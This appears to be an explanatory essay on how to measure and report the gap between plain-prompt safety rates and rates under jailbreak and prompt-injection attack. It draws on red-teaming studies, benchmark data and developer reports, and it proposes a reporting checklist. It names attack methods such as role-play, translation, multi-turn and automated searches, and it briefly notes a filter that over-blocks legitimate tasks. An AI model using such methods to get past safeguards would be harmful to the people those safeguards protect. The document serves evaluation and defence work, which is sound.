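The time people take to find a failure can reveal an improvement that an average-case evaluation misses. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a language model that continued short stories. The filter had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers paid contractors to find injuries that the filter missed, then trained it on these examples.

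Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure before this training and 44 minutes after it. The researchers also built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter and suggested replacements. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes before the training and 26 minutes after it.

In the average-case evaluation, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 harmful continuations from the ordinary distribution both before and after the training. The test couldn't have detected even a large improvement, because two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

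The training doubled the search time, but giving attackers a better tool removed most of that gain. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to break the improved filter, compared with 20 minutes to break the original filter without the tool. The training examples came from the same kinds of attack as the final test, so the filter may have improved less against other kinds.

The failures that contractors found after the training were somewhat less serious, and more often implied an injury than described one. Ziegler and colleagues could still find more serious failures with the tool, partly because they searched differently. Time to failure therefore depends on who is searching and what they count as a failure, as well as on the model.

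Anthropic has tested its filters for much longer. It runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and the title of its 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming". Dividing the total hours by the number of jailbreaks found gives the average time per jailbreak. If none were found, the rule of three gives a rough lower bound. 3,000 hours without a success would suggest an average of at least 1,000 hours per success, as long as future attackers were no better than the testers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automates the search, shows why that condition matters. One run produced 135 versions of the text it places before a request, and together these got past the deployed filters on nearly every request.

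The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies said its experts had eventually broken every system they tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times as easy to break as models that companies run on their own servers. These figures are for earlier models than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so they may not describe current safeguards.

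The time needed to jailbreak some systems rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Every system still failed, so a worst-case evaluation that recorded only whether each system broke would have missed this 42-fold increase. Davies attributes the gains to work on safeguards rather than to more capable models. In the institute's data, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

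## How to report the gap

A single failure rate can't show the gap. A tester needs two, one for plain requests and one for requests under attack. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes both. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and a measure they call the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate on plain prompts} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

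The test for text models starts with 1,200 plain prompts covering twelve kinds of harm. A program rewrites every prompt with each of at least 19 attack tactics, such as role-play or translation. All the attacks are static and take a single turn. The judge, a language model, gets the original prompt and the answer without the attack's disguise, so it is less likely to count an answer that has drifted to a harmless subject as a successful attack.

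For 39 text models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% on plain prompts to 60.07% under attack, a gap of about 20 percentage points. For five models that accept images as well as text, it fell from 83.25% to 57.98%, a gap of about 25 points, although MLCommons tried only two tactics on them.

MLCommons also turns the rates into grades, and 35 of the 39 text models got a lower grade under attack. Its results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, grades a model "Good" if between 7.7% and 23.1% of its answers are unsafe, and "Fair" up to 46.3%. Grades are easy to read, but they can hide a large gap or exaggerate a small one. A model whose unsafe rate rose from 8% to 23% under attack would stay "Good", while one that went from 23% to 24% would drop to "Fair".

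MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In June, the MLCommons website still listed only the draft of version 0.5.

### The average attack and the best attack

The safe rate under attack is an average over tactics. Suppose a tester tries $K$ attacks on every request. Let $R_k$ be the share of requests that attack $k$ breaks, and $R_0$ the share on which the model fails in plain words. The Resilience Gap is then

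$$G_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k - R_0$$

The tester could instead count a request as broken if anything worked on it. With $f_{g,k} = 1$ when attack $k$ breaks request $g$, and $k = 0$ for the plain prompt, this gives the union over attacks:

$$G_{\text{union}} = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_{0 \le k \le K} f_{g,k}\Big] - R_0$$

The mean gap across attacks can be very different from the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. Suppose that a model never fails on plain prompts and that each of 20 attacks independently breaks 10% of requests. The mean gap is 10 points, but the chance that no attack breaks a given request is only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$, so 88% of requests are broken by at least one attack. With the same mean gap, that share would be only 10% if all the attacks broke the same requests, and 100% if they overlapped as little as possible.

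The mean safe-response rate measures how safe a model is against an attacker who picks one attack at random. An attacker who knows which attack works best would use that one, and an attacker with more time would try them all. For GPT-5.2, the mean over 30 attacks was 54% safe responses, but only 6% of requests got a safe response under every attack.

MLCommons' own results suggest that the average hides much larger gaps. The mean gap for text models was about 20 points, yet all but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points. Two tactics lowered safe rates much more than the rest, and one had almost no effect. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker tactics dilute the effect of the stronger ones. For example, if a model fails on 20% of plain prompts and one attack raises this to 60%, the gap is 40 points. Adding three attacks that leave the failure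 rate at 20% would cut the mean gap to 10 points, although the model is no safer. Adding attacks can't reduce the union, which is the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeds.

Goel and colleagues say that their benchmark isn't an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs only one success. They could calculate the union, meaning the set of prompts on which at least one tactic succeeds, without further testing, since they already record the result of every tactic on every prompt.

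The mean is still useful because the union tends to grow with the number of attacks, so a union over 10 attacks isn't comparable with one over 30. The union also magnifies the errors of a poor judge.

### When an attack seems to make a model safer

A Resilience Gap can be negative. One of the five image-and-text models scored better under attack than on plain prompts. Among the text models, all but one of the tactics made at least one model safer on average. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise the attack, or that the disguise may confuse it, in which case it may not decode the request well enough to give a harmful answer.

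The union gap can't be negative, because it counts the plain prompt as one of the attacker's attempts. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 requests in plain words and on 15 when they are disguised, including 5 that it handled safely in plain words. The mean gap is −5 points, but an attacker who tries both versions succeeds on 25 requests, so the union gap is +5. A negative figure therefore means that the tester averaged over attacks, left out the plain prompt, or used different requests or scoring in the two tests.

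A comparison from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security tools, includes negative gaps. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and about 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The multi-turn success rate was 55 percentage points higher than the single-turn rate for Gemini 3 Pro but 35 points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite.

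Neither figure measures the gap between average-case evaluation and worst-case search. The single-turn prompts were already attacks, some using impersonation or paraphrase, and the multi-turn test used different prompts. A multi-turn attacker could open with the single-turn prompt, so on the same requests the true worst case over several turns must be at least as bad as the single-turn result. The negative figures for three Nova models must therefore come from the choice of prompts, the scoring or a weak multi-turn search.

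The comparison better supports another of Conley and Chang's conclusions, that a ranking from one test may not hold in another. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, at 7.89%, but failed on about 34% of the single-turn prompts. The multi-turn rates may also look low because they measure the share of attacks that succeeded, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher.

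### How judge errors distort the gap

Goel and colleagues tested their judge on a set of 921 labelled items, which they disguised with all the attack tactics. It called 17.1% of unsafe answers safe and 29.7% of safe answers unsafe. If a model's true failure rate is $t$, the rate that such a judge measures is on average

$$m = (1 - 0.171)\,t + 0.297\,(1 - t) = 0.297 + 0.532\,t$$

Suppose a model truly fails on 10% of plain prompts and on 40% under attack. The judge would measure 35% and 51%, reducing the gap from 30 points to 16. Subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the constant 0.297 and leaves 0.532 times the true gap. Dividing the measured gap by 0.532 recovers the 30 points but nearly doubles the margin of error. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way.

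MLCommons chose this judge from five candidates. With the error rates of the other four, the same 30-point gap would have appeared to be between 4 and 15 points.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for plain and disguised prompts, and they apparently weren't for MLCommons' text models. Under the formula, even a model that never failed would have a measured failure rate of 29.7%. But the average measured rate on plain prompts was only 20.1%, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often on those prompts.

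That difference can create a gap by itself. For the image-and-text models, Goel and colleagues found that a version of the judge wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe answers to plain prompts. If the text judge had flagged 9.0% of safe answers to plain prompts and 29.7% of safe answers to disguised ones, a model that never failed would seem to have a gap of 20.7 points, slightly more than the average gap MLCommons reported. We don't know the text judge's error rates on plain prompts, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 20 points. MLCommons describes the error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

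False alarms inflate the union more than the mean. If the judge wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 20 safe answers for 99.9% of requests. MLCommons would therefore need a much more accurate judge, or people to check the apparent successes, before it could report a meaningful union.

Using the same judge for both tests is necessary but not sufficient. MLCommons had to replace the judge from its earlier safety benchmark, partly because some attack prompts were too long for it. It then rescored the plain prompts with the new judge instead of reusing the old results. Otherwise, part of the gap could have come from the change of judge.

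Testers should also use the same requests in both tests, because a harder set in one would change the gap. Using the same requests makes the estimate more precise, too. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 plain requests and, when attacked, fails on those 10 and 20 others. The 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 8 points. It would be about 11 points if the same failure rates came from two separate sets of 100 requests.

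### Differences and ratios

The MLCommons result for text models can sound very different depending on how the change is calculated. The safe rate fell by about 20 percentage points, or about 25% of its original value, while the unsafe rate nearly doubled, from 20.1% to 39.9%. Goel and colleagues report the difference as "19.81%", which a reader could mistake for a relative change.

Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. The table shows both the difference between the two rates and their ratio for five of their models.

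| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.3 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.5 | 1.8 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.2 | 0.2 |

The 15-point rule selects Grok, whose rate rose 1.8-fold, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold. A threefold threshold, for example, would do the reverse. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many extra requests an attacker can break, while the ratio is better for detecting changes in rare but serious failures. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is less than one point, but it makes the failure 100 times as common.

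Ratios are less reliable when the first rate is very low, and they are undefined when it is zero. GPT-5.4 failed on only about 55 single-turn prompts. Assuming the multi-turn attacks were independent and split evenly among the models, the 95% interval is about 6.6 to 12.2 for its ratio and 18 to 26 points for its difference.

A small gap can also mean that the model was already failing often on plain prompts. On prompts about sexual content, the MLCommons text models had the smallest gap of the twelve categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, at 52.9%. On hate speech they had the largest gap, at 25.7 points, yet their safe rate under attack was 63.2%, one of the highest. A developer could shrink the gap just by making the model worse on plain prompts.

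### What developers publish

Among the leading developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how prompt injection success grows with repeated attempts. The table collects results for several Claude models from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
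|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% at 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 5.5% at 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | The same general test | 2.0% at 15 attempts |

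A reader couldn't have calculated the later figures for Opus 4.5 from the first one. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard, the figure after 100 attempts would have been 99%, but it was 63%.

The results for Opus 4.6 depend even more on the task. Attacks never succeeded in a coding environment, but usually succeeded within 200 attempts when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, so an average would not be accurate for either task.

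The table doesn't show a clear trend from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 because the tests and the numbers of attempts differ. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared fairly, since both were given the same test with 15 attempts. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios against the same attacker.

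Scoring can also change between cards. According to notes by hugobowne in *Gray Swan*, Anthropic and Gray Swan found and corrected grading errors in a prompt injection benchmark before publishing the results for Claude Mythos Preview. Older results on that benchmark may need regrading before anyone compares them with newer ones.

OpenAI and Google published less on prompt injection in the spring of 2026. According to a VentureBeat comparison, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra improves on this by reporting both static and adaptive jailbreak tests, but the two sets of tests use different prompts.

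These results show how well a model resists attack, but they don't measure the gap. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate sections for plain harmful requests, multi-turn conversations, the robustness of safeguards and prompt injection. The headings in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) suggest that the November card for the next version has much the same layout. The sections cover different tasks, so a reader can't find the gap by subtracting one rate from another. A developer could measure it with little extra work by also running the plain version of each request from its attack tests.

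Independent testers face the same choice. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. It reports the chance of a break in one attempt, which is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five tests into one index. Four are public evaluations, and the fifth checks whether a model still refuses under common attacks. If all five counted equally, a model that scored 95% on the public tests and 55% under attack would get 87%, the same as a model that scored 87% on everything. The index may help a customer who wants a general comparison, but someone worried about attackers needs the separate scores.

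### A minimum set of results

A useful report of the gap can fit on one page. It should include at least the following:

1. Both failure rates, with the number of requests behind each, as well as the difference. MLCommons' smallest gap was in the category where models were least safe under attack.
2. A statement that both tests used the same requests and the same judge. Cisco's negative figures show what can happen when the prompts differ.
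3. The mean over attacks, the result for the best single attack, and the union including the plain prompt, along with the number of attacks. A mean of 10% can go with a union of 88%.
4. The judge's error rates, which people have checked separately on plain and attacked prompts. A difference in false alarms could by itself produce a gap as large as the one MLCommons found. For the union, people should also check the apparent successes.
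5. Success rates at fixed numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100. Opus 4.5 went from 4.7% to 63% over that range. Budget@$\tau$ can add the number of attempts needed to break a chosen share of requests.
6. What else the attacker spent. A risk-compute curve covers computation, but a report should also give the dollar cost and the hours of expert work, since an attempt can take very different amounts of each.
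7. Who or what searched, with what access, and whether the attacks were adaptive. Willison (2026) points out that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker models completely but not a copy of itself.
8. The exact system tested, including its system prompt, safeguards and reasoning setting. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn failure rate from 88% to 43%. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable set-ups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt it was 47%.
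9. Results for each kind of harm and each kind of task, with confidence intervals. Opus 4.6's results for coding and computer use had little in common, and an overall average would have hidden this. Small categories need wide intervals, as Conley and Chang had only about five multi-turn attacks per model in most of theirs.
10. How often the system refuses harmless requests or fails at ordinary work. PIGuard looked strong against prompt injection partly because it blocked so many legitimate tasks.

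In an invented example, a developer reports that a model failed on 12 of 400 plainly worded requests (3%). Twenty static attacks succeeded on an average of 6% of the same requests. The best attack succeeded on 15%, and at least one succeeded on 35%, after people had checked every apparent success. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per request succeeded on 52%. A reader could use these figures to compare the model with its successor, and could see that calling the model "97% safe" would leave out most of what the tests found.
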